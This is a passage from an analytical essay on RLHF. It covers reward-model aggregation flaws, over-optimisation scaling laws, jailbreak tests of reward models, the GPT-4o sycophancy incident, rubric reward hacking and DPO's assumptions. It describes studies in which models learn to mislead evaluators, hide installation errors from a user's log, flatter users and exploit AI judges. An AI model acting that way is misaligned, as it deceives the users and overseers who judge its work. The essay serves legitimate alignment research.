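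Their main theorem concerns a reward model with unlimited data from randomly chosen pairs. It ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose 55% of labelers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, C, A. Each answer then wins this often:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
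| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority prefers A to B and A to C, but B has the highest average win rate because everyone prefers it to C. If we fit the Bradley–Terry formula to these percentages and set A's reward at 0, B gets about 0.53 and C about −0.99. The model then predicts that people will choose B over A 63% of the time, although only 45% do. Training widens this gap. With the KL weight of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, a reward advantage of 0.53 multiplies B's odds against A by about 40,000.

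B leads because the data include comparisons with C. If labelers had only compared A with B, A would have led by 0.20. So the rewards for two answers can depend on which other answers are in the data. Stiennon and colleagues therefore partly determined the rewards, without meaning to, when they chose which models to sample.

A committee might reasonably pick B as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last, while 45% of people rank A last. But a team using RLHF adopts this voting rule without having decided to, along with its weaknesses, such as rewarding people who misreport their preferences. If the 55% pretended to rank the answers A, C, B, then B's average would fall to 45%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 55%.

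Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose one point in wasted time when the chatbot includes this information, and the other 20% gain 50 points. The average gain is 9.2 points, but four out of five comparisons go against including it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers proved that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. This limit also applies to richer models of human choice, unless they use another source of information.

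A theorem also shows that the reward model still ranks options by their average value if hidden differences between people affect every option in the same way, like independent random noise with the same spread. Labelers whose preferences vary in unrelated ways therefore do little harm. The ranking can go wrong when the differences depend on the option, for example when one group needs information that another finds tedious.

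### A test on language models

Siththaranjan and his co-authors tested their theory on comparisons that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had collected. For half of these, labelers had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half the more harmless one. A reward model trained on both halves has no input that indicates which criterion the labeler used.

The researchers gave each reward model pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. One answer in each pair was safe and the other complied. They suspected that some jailbreaks work because the model combines the goals of helpfulness and harmlessness, so a harmful answer can be helpful enough to outweigh its harm.

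They also built a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. Suppose an answer explains clearly how to build a weapon. Labelers judging helpfulness would rate it highly and those judging harm would rate it poorly, so the model should predict a wide range of scores. A cautious designer can then rank answers by the score each has only a 1% chance of falling below.

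| Reward model | Trained on | Prefers the jailbroken answer | Picks the more helpful answer on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, ranked by the bottom | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The richer model did worse than the standard one until the researchers changed how they used it. Ranking by the bottom of the range then cut failures to about half the standard rate, but lowered helpfulness by two percentage points. A second version, which described each range by a mean and a spread, followed the same pattern: failures rose to 30.5%, then fell to 20.3%. So the benefit came from both modeling disagreement and choosing to be careful where people disagree. Someone had to make that choice, and it wouldn't suit every task,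 since a writing assistant that avoided anything a few readers might dislike would be dull.

The richer models were better at revealing the problem. In the mean-and-spread version, the answer itself accounted for 77 to 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on one goal, but 53% when it was trained on a mix of both. A team could use such a drop as a warning that its labelers were answering different questions, even if nobody had recorded which question each labeler answered.

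The test only scored existing answers. The researchers did not train a chatbot on the new reward, so they could only expect the improvement to carry over to one. The disagreement also came from two sets of instructions, which a team could have handled by training two reward models. It is less clear how well the method would find subtler differences among labelers who all had the same instructions. A range of scores also reveals only disagreement, so if all the labelers make the same mistake, the model will give a narrow range around a wrong score.

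### The case for keeping the crude model

Language models give the crude approach an advantage that IRL researchers didn't have. Their algorithms usually had to infer a person's wishes from a few demonstrations and a list of possible rewards. A reward model for text starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of human writing, including complaints, advice, reviews and arguments about what people want, so the comparisons mostly have to bring out and adjust what it has learned. This would help explain why GPT-2 needed so few judgments to learn a cheerful style, and why InstructGPT's training carried over to French.

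Pretraining also supplies much of the background knowledge that people use to guess each other's intentions. But human writing contains people's errors as well as their wishes, and the model learns both. Even a reward model that has learned that people often misjudge things may not correct for their mistakes, because it is trained to predict what labelers choose.

Teams also had no better model ready to use. Hong and colleagues note that Rohin Shah and his co-authors tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan later found that knowing what kind of irrational behaviour to expect can make inference more accurate than it would be from watching a perfect expert. That is a good reason to study biases, but a team that guessed the wrong one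 would have a more complicated model and another source of error.

More data can make up for some flaws in the formula, as the delivery van example showed. The OpenAI teams could buy more comparisons, so a richer formula that only saved labels would have helped them little. But more data doesn't help with the 55% and 45% who want different things, because the Borda result holds even with unlimited data.

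InstructGPT's results and the method's rapid spread showed that the crude model produced assistants people wanted to use, which is the strongest practical evidence for it. If the error model had been bad enough to make the reward useless, researchers would probably have noticed. But this evidence compares RLHF with no RLHF, and neither the 2019 nor the 2020 team reported training the same model with a richer account of human choice. Success with customers also measures what most of them prefer. In the college example, removing the information about grants would have raised the chatbot's ratings.

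## Did the risks the designers had named come about?

By 2020, the people who built RLHF had warned in print that a system might exploit its reward model, that labelers might take shortcuts, and that people would struggle to judge difficult work. They had also proposed remedies, such as debate and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people to judge. They had stated this part of their bet openly. Their warnings have largely proved right, but there is much less evidence that the remedies came into use.

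### How far to trust a reward model

Stiennon and colleagues had seen labelers' ratings fall while the reward model's scores kept rising, but each measurement required new human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing the labelers with another model. They took a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model judged 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of these judgments to train smaller reward models, known as proxies, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized answers against a proxy and used the gold model to measure the quality of the answers.

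They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, has the language model write $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is roughly how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Suppose that for best-of-$n$, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2. The true reward then peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 lowers the true reward to 1.16, even though the proxy reward is higher. When $d$ reaches 5, the true reward is back where it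 started.

Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. The formula also fit the new results, which is better evidence than a close fit to data they had already seen. Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the true reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance.

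At any given distance from the original model, runs with a KL penalty had no higher gold reward than runs without one. The penalty only made the reward level off earlier, so stopping the run early would have had the same effect. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

They explain the fall in true reward much as the 2017 team had explained the Pong agent's endless volleys. If a proxy differed from the true reward only by well-behaved random noise, optimising against it would bring smaller gains than the proxy predicted, but never a loss. They attribute the loss mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

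Fresh feedback should therefore help, and the formula gives an estimate of how much. Suppose a team covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total reward is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The last term is the benefit of continuing to ask people for feedback. It supports the 2017 advice about feedback during training, but the researchers calculated it under simplifying assumptions and left the experiment to others.

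Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of feedback. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, it grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

A team with few comparisons should stop optimizing early, and collecting more comparisons brings slow progress. When the number of comparisons, $M$, is the limit, the attainable gain grows with the square root of $\log M$, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 41%. This formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well, although $\log M$ without the square root sometimes fitted about as well. The experiments again used a large reward model in place of people, and Aouad and colleagues did not train a language model against their proxies.

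In both sets of experiments, the gold model is right by definition, so the curves measure only how far a reward model departs from its labelers. They leave out any gap between the labelers' judgments and what the labelers want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this second source of over-optimisation and give the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

### Wrong answers that convince people

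To measure how often training leads models to mislead people, researchers need a task that labelers sometimes get wrong but someone else can answer correctly. Critics worried that RLHF would hide problems by training models to avoid anything that looked bad. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano replied that researchers could train a model with a weak overseer and check it with a stronger one to get realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. He counted this as a reason to build RLHF.

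*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind. Jacob Steinhardt, who had co-written the 2017 essay on misspecification, also co-wrote this paper. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators each had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

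For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
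|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy hardly improved. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on tests, which the programs often passed. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often.

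These figures may largely reflect faults in the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But until someone repeats the other experiments without the bugs, the table is poor evidence of how often or how strongly ordinary RLHF has this effect.

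### Evaluators who see only the log

People can also misjudge a system's work because part of it is hidden from them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalized this problem, which the robot hand had shown, in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Two of them, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, had worked on the IRL and assistance games that RLHF set aside. In their model, an evaluator sees some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares two runs by how good each probably was. Standard RLHF then trains the system to do whatever looks best to the evaluator.

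In one example, an assistant installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant can run a command that hides error messages. Suppose a failed installation scores −5 and hiding the failure lowers the score to −6. If the log shows nothing, the user can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure (−6) or never tried (0). A user who thinks both equally likely gives the silent log −3. That is higher than the −5 for a visible failure, so the assistant learns to hide its errors.

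A user who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values the log at −5.4, so the assistant no longer gains by hiding errors. But this user would also punish an assistant that had sensibly decided not to try, because its log looks the same.

Lang and his co-authors call the first kind of failure deceptive inflation, in which a system looks better by making people overestimate the result more. They call the second overjustification, in which a system sacrifices too much actual performance to correct people's underestimates. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving how much work they did last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that behaviour chosen to look best to the evaluator must have at least one of these faults whenever it differs from the best behaviour, provided that what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened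 and not on chance.

Lang and colleagues also tried the richer error model that early RLHF lacked, by telling the algorithm exactly what a simulated evaluator could see and would believe. Standard RLHF had failed in all four of their small test cases. The richer model led to the best behaviour in three, although they attributed one of these successes to luck. In that case and the one that still failed, several sets of wishes would have produced the same judgments, so the algorithm could not tell which set was right. Modelling the evaluator can therefore help, but a team would need to know what its labelers believe about things they can't see, and even knowing this perfectly might not be enough.

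### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A failure of this general kind reached the public on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert gives an example in which the model replied "That's incredibly powerful" to a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet.

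OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem from 2 May, describes an update to GPT-4o, which was already trained on several reward signals. The update added one based on how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI thought this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their clicks probably made the problem worse.

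The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a small trial with real users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone, and nobody formally flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of the tests required before release measured it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

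Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 that evaluating a model with the same people whose judgments trained it is dangerous. OpenAI's user trial had much the same flaw. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the company used the same kind of approval to train the model and to decide whether it was ready. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

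By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The quick reversal supports the 2017 hope that people can correct bad behaviour once they notice it. But this time they had to notice it in a product that, by OpenAI's count, 500 million people used every week.

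The post-mortem is OpenAI's own early assessment of a failure that embarrassed it. OpenAI published no experiment retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy that signal caused. The account is still more credible than most, because OpenAI admits overruling a warning from its own testers.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold a model back for problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials go well. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. These measures mostly change who can stop a release. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to change the reward by giving much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might discourage crude flattery, which people tire of, but it would not help someone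 who remains happy for months with an assistant that confirms their mistakes.

### What became of the remedies

The designers deserve credit for foreseeing much of this. They also presented RLHF as a first step, so their bet depended partly on what followed it. In January 2023, Christiano still called debate and recursive reward modelling "plausible approaches" for systems somewhat beyond human ability, and he listed better tools for human judges among the future work he was excited about.

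The following year, the remedies were still mostly experiments. Wen and colleagues list several ways researchers had used language models to help human evaluators: splitting a task into smaller parts, writing tests for programs, criticising an answer, and debating it. They point out that most of this research had not tested whether the help works against subtle, misleading errors, and urge developers to use such help at scale. Lang and his co-authors write that nobody yet knows how to draw out a model's knowledge of events its evaluator can't see, the problem set out in the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge.

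OpenAI's description of its training in 2025, from a post-mortem on one faulty update, gives little sign that this had changed. Its reward signals reflected whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The post-mortem does not mention debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling. The omission is weak evidence, because OpenAI had no particular reason to mention them there and may have used AI assistance to produce some of the signals.

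A different kind of AI evaluation has clearly spread, in which a language model scores another model's answers against a list of criteria, called a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as widely adopted for open-ended tasks and traces its use as a reward to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a fixed set of written principles.

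The remedies that Christiano, Irving and Leike had proposed use AI systems to help a person, who remains the judge. When an AI system grades with a rubric, it is the judge, and people influence its judgments mainly through the criteria. This makes each judgment much cheaper, and cost had been the 2017 team's main concern. But it improves accuracy only if the AI system makes fewer serious mistakes than a person would.

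AI judges make systematic mistakes too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a judge's score $J$ as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $B$ is the judge's bias, such as a liking for long or flattering answers. Reward hacking occurs when training increases $B$ instead of the true reward. This is the distinction between noise and bias that Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had drawn for human choices in 2015.

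*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained with a rubric that put about 90% of its weight on whether an answer contained particular facts. The model therefore learned to write longer answers with more claims. The judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's for 85.8% of prompts. Judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%, and the trained model's answers had become less accurate. The rubric rewarded something that was easy to check, as perhaps happened with the copied sentences of 2019.

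Researchers are working on defences. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts, and describes another method that randomly leaves out some criteria at every step, so that the model never trains against the same rubric twice. It also lists ensembles of reward models among the common defences against over-optimisation. The 2017 algorithm had used ensembles for a different purpose, and the language teams had dropped them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicts which of a judge's known weaknesses a model will exploit, so that a team can reject a bad judge before training begins. These methods help protect a reward from being exploited, but they don't give people a better way to judge work they don't understand.

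Even the original remedies might not have prevented the GPT-4o episode. Debate and recursive reward modelling are meant for tasks too hard for a person to judge alone. Anyone can see that a reply to a self-declared prophet is flattering, and some users clicked thumbs-up because they enjoyed being flattered. An AI assistant could have pointed out the flattery, but that would have helped only if the users then preferred an answer that contradicted them.

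## Why do warnings get lost when a method is passed on?

OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for some time before the GPT-4o update, but none of their pre-release tests measured it. So people can know about a warning and still not act on it. In other cases they never see the warning, because it is in a paper their field no longer cites. How much these failures matter depends on whether RLHF lost anything it needed, and people who know the history disagree about that.

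### Two accounts of what happened

Lambert and colleagues attribute the problem to a change of domain. Reinforcement learning took much of its mathematics from control engineering, where a task such as moving a machine with as little energy as possible has a measurable best solution. Researchers then applied the same tools to language, where what counts as good is much less clear. Lambert and colleagues list ten premises behind RLHF, four explicit and six implicit. One implicit premise is that comparing pairs of answers is a suitable way to represent human values. Another is that a reward function remains a good target even though people's preferences shift over time and between contexts. For example, labelers' preferences may change as they work through a long series of answers, but training treats their judgments as independent.

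Their history of ideas goes back to the seventeenth century and shows that RLHF rests on old premises, but it doesn't show which researchers had stopped noticing them. The 2017 team stated several of these premises in footnotes, so they had noticed those.

Chan's explanation is that the richer theory was too hard to use, and his own early research is a good example. Standard assistance games assume that people know what they want. As an intern at UC Berkeley in 2017, Chan began to study people who don't yet know, such as someone who has never tasted durian. The robot then has to estimate both what the person likes and what they currently believe about their own tastes, which makes the calculation much harder. He eventually simplified the problem to a person and a robot choosing repeatedly among a few options with unknown payoffs.

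In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, the second part of his post-mortem, Chan says the paper's most important result is that a robot can do badly even in the long run if it ignores the person's learning, because it may prevent the person from discovering what they like. But he saw no obvious way to build this into a practical algorithm, and he now thinks the insight was new at the time but not very useful.

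The two accounts are compatible. Assistance games may have been too hard to apply to large models, which would be a good reason not to use them. But labelers still make the mistakes that assistance games were meant to handle, and a paper can mention those mistakes without solving an assistance game.

### Assistance games in Minecraft

The difficulty Chan describes may also be shrinking. Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, but Laidlaw and colleagues, who include Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, built one with more than $10^{400}$ in Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. A person sees the blueprint of a house, but the assistant doesn't. Both gain a point whenever either places or removes a block correctly, and both lose a point for each error. The assistant therefore has to work out the plan from what the person does.

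A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. The assistant didn't know the plan and got most blocks wrong at first, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers then trained a network to predict both the finished house and the person's next action, and used these predictions to search ahead for useful moves. With a simulated partner, the new assistant built 27% of the house, and the partner's building actions fell from 200 to 158.

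Sixteen people then built the same house alone and with three assistants, in random order. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work in a fairly complex setting, but it doesn't show that they're better than RLHF. Laidlaw and his co-authors did not train an assistant with RLHF, because labelers could hardly judge a single move, such as a step to the left, in isolation. The imitating assistant corresponds only to the first stage of instruction tuning.

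Their tests of human models are more relevant to what early RLHF left out. Training an assistant in an assistance game requires a simulated person, so the researchers built eight. Two pursued the goal almost optimally, one of them with the random error that the exponential rule describes. These two models predicted real players' actions very badly, with average penalties of 12.2 and 6.9, compared with about 2 for models that learned from recordings of players. Assistants trained with these two also did worst when paired with the other simulated people. The best assistants had trained with models that combined imitation with planning.

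In this setting, the way the researchers modelled human error mattered a great deal. But they could learn how people fall short of a goal because they had given each player the blueprint, so they knew the goal. Nobody has that kind of information about what a chatbot's user really wants, so the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann described still applies to chatbots.

### Is a reward function the right target?

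*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to assistance games as well as RLHF, because both assume that a reward function can represent what a person wants. A reward function ranks every pair of options, but people sometimes have no common scale for comparing them. Someone choosing between a career abroad and caring for a parent may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good.

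Zhi-Xuan et al. accept reward functions for limited tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade cost against quality. They point out that labelers' judgments are usually limited in scope too. In 2017 labelers judged how well a robot did its task, and in 2022 they judged how well an answer followed an instruction. Neither group judged what would be good for someone overall or over many years. For general assistants, Zhi-Xuan et al. would replace individual preferences with standards that suit the system's role and are negotiated by the people affected.

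They present this as a research agenda and say they don't aim to argue decisively for any one claim. Their paper has no experiment comparable to the Minecraft study. The paper also shows that critics of RLHF disagree about what is missing. Laidlaw and his colleagues want the machine to be uncertain about a person's reward function, while Zhi-Xuan and her colleagues doubt that such a function can capture what matters.

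The older warnings were still in the literature in 2024. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Christiano's 2015 distinction between narrow and ambitious value learning, and cite both him and Steinhardt on the danger of leaving important biases out of a model. They observe that awareness of the limits is growing but most applied work continues as before. If they are right, forgetting is only part of the explanation, and we also need to look at how researchers pass a method on.

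### Starting the story with the latest paper

A paper usually explains where its method comes from, and the easiest source to start with is a recent paper that used it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a simpler way to train language models on comparisons. It takes its description of RLHF from the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues and later work on language models. The 2019 paper is a sensible starting point because it explains the KL penalty, and *Direct Preference Optimization* repeats those reasons. But Ziegler's team had already dropped the allowance for random answers, so someone who starts with their paper won't learn that the allowance existed.

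They also write that learning from human preferences typically uses a fixed batch of judgments, which the 2017 team had warned against six years earlier after their Pong experiment. Pretrained models and the KL penalty were among the reasons for the change, but a reader who sees only the new convention won't know that its justification depends on them.

A missing citation doesn't prove that anyone forgot the earlier work. By Chan's account, his paper on people who are still learning their tastes doesn't cite cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), although CIRL clearly inspired it. He hadn't forgotten CIRL, and recalls that the CIRL paper's first author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, suggested the project to him. Chan thinks he left the reference out because he overreacted to reviewers' comments on an earlier submission, and says he would now put it back. His memory isn't perfect, since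 he names different conferences in the two parts of his post-mortem, but he has no obvious motive to invent an embarrassing omission.

His case suggests caution in interpreting the reference lists of the language papers. Authors may leave out a source they know well because of reviewers, lack of space or a wish to reach a different audience. Whatever the reason, the omission leaves later readers without a reference to follow.

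### Simulated labelers

Real labelers are slow and expensive, so researchers often test new methods on programs that imitate them. In the 2017 paper's robotics experiments, for example, Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs for each result with synthetic feedback but had only one run for each result with people.

*B-Pref* turned this practice into a public benchmark, so that researchers could compare algorithms on the same tasks. Kimin Lee, Anca Dragan and their co-authors knew that a labeler who always answers correctly is unrealistic. They therefore wrote six simulated "teachers", five of them with a different departure from the ideal:

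| Teacher | How it compares two clips |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Picks at random, with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry model |
| Mistake | Reverses the oracle's answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 10% less weight than the step after it |

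The myopic teacher makes a systematic mistake because it neglects the beginning of every clip. But all six teachers in the benchmark calculate their answers from the task's true reward rather than from images, so none of them could mistake a robot hand in front of an object for one that is holding it. A method could therefore do well with every teacher and still learn behavior that deceives people.

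Lee and his co-authors admit that perhaps none of the teachers matches real behaviour exactly, and they cite research by Chan, Andrew Critch and Dragan to support their warning about systematic biases. But people can run the benchmark without reading the paper. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences, adopts versions of the oracle, equal and mistake teachers. It even keeps the earlier work's threshold of 0.1, which helps decide when two clips count as equal.

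Studies have also found different results with real and simulated labelers. Ibarz and colleagues found in 2018 that human feedback was clearly worse than synthetic feedback in three of their nine Atari games and better in only one. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one competing method did much worse with simulated labelers than with people, although the new method outperformed its competitors with both. The paper concludes that researchers should not treat the two kinds of labeler as interchangeable.

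The choice of which clips to show may be another example. In *B-Pref*'s tests on a four-legged robot, choosing clips that the reward model was unsure about worked better than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues had found no such benefit in Atari games, and the later study of real judgments of summaries found none either. The comparison isn't conclusive because both the tasks and the labelers differ, but a team that relied only on the benchmark would probably expect too much from the technique.

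### Defaults in released code

People can use software every day without noticing a choice built into it. *B-Pref* also released reference code for PrefPPO, its version of the 2017 method with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper describes the reward model with the plain Bradley–Terry formula and doesn't mention the 10% allowance for random answers. PrefPPO often did badly with teachers that gave wrong answers.

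Restoring the allowance might not have helped much. The team tried label smoothing, a related correction that trains the model to be less certain of every label, and found it ineffective. But someone who uses PrefPPO as a stand-in for the 2017 method could easily conclude that the original had no protection against labeling mistakes.

Clearly stated assumptions are easier to revisit, as with the 2017 footnote about rewards that depend on the whole history. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) took up the same problem with a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Its reward model uses everything in the clip up to the current moment and learns how much weight to give each moment, since people tend to remember striking events.

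They tested it on judgments from real people. On four maze tasks, agents trained with the usual reward model averaged 20 points, compared with 49 for the new model and 59 for agents that learned from the true reward. On tasks with a robot arm, the new model's advantage was only about two points. An older kind of network that also considered the history scored 24 in the mazes, so dropping the assumption was not enough by itself. Still, Kim and his co-authors had a specific assumption to challenge and a standard formula to change. A researcher has much less to work with when a paper never mentions the mistake labelers might be making.

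### An assumption inside the algorithm

The Bradley–Terry model is harder to notice in DPO because DPO has no separate reward model. Rafailov and his colleagues found standard RLHF complex and often unstable, and showed how to train the language model directly on people's choices.

Their derivation starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. With $\rho$ again for the original model and $\beta$ for the penalty's weight, it is

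$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers to prompt $x$ add up to 1. It is very expensive to calculate for a language model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So if we know how much more likely the best policy makes an answer, we know the answer's reward, except for a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. For two answers to the same prompt, the unknown term is the same and cancels out:

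$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\rho(y_1|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2|x)}{\rho(y_2|x)}\right)$$

DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the model in training and adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the labelers' choices. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has made the first answer 1,000 times more likely than it was and the second 1,000 times less likely. The two logarithms are about 6.9 and −6.9, so the difference is 13.8. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 1.38, and the model predicts that a labeler will prefer the first answer 80% of the time.

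Rafailov and colleagues reported that this elegant simplification did at least as well as standard RLHF on summaries and short dialogues, in tests using models with up to six billion parameters. They also state clearly that they assume the Bradley–Terry model or a generalisation of it to rankings.

But DPO also relies on the assumption in its calculation, where the term with $Z(x)$ cancels only if the error model uses just the difference in reward. In standard RLHF, a team can change the error model without changing the reinforcement learning. In DPO, the 2017 allowance for random answers would still work, because it changes the probability only after the rewards are subtracted. A model in which labelers guess more often when both answers are bad would not work, because it also depends on how good the answers are. The term with $Z(x)$ would then remain, and the team would have to estimate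 it.

Slips also affect the trained model more directly in DPO. Its training rule gives a pair more weight the more strongly the model's rewards contradict the label. Suppose the model correctly gives one answer a reward 10 higher than the other, and the labeler hits the wrong key. The mislabeled pair gets a weight of almost 1, while a correctly labeled pair with the same gap gets about 0.00005. With the 2017 allowance for slips, the mislabeled pair's weight would fall below 0.001. The reward model in standard RLHF has the same weakness, but a team can examine it before using it to train the language model, whereas in DPO the slip changes the language model itself.

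### Making a warning last

Casper and colleagues propose that developers who train a system with RLHF disclose how they chose and trained labelers, how they picked the examples, what kind of feedback they collected, and how they checked its quality. Developers would also report the formula they used to fit the reward model and how they modelled disagreement, for example as noise. Reporting how they modelled disagreement would have let auditors and other outsiders see the main assumption of early RLHF.

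Lambert and colleagues would add tests of the reward model, because developers have rarely released reward models or evaluated them rigorously. One test would check whether a text's score stays the same when someone rewords it without changing its meaning. Another would search for strings of text that get absurdly high scores, so that developers find them before reinforcement learning does. They also recommend "Reward Reports", documents that a team updates as its goals and system change.

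These proposals would help outsiders check a method, but disclosure alone doesn't make people reconsider it. Ouyang and colleagues described their labelers in detail, and *B-Pref* states the limits of its teachers. Reporting that "we modelled disagreement as noise" helps only readers who already know why that might be wrong.

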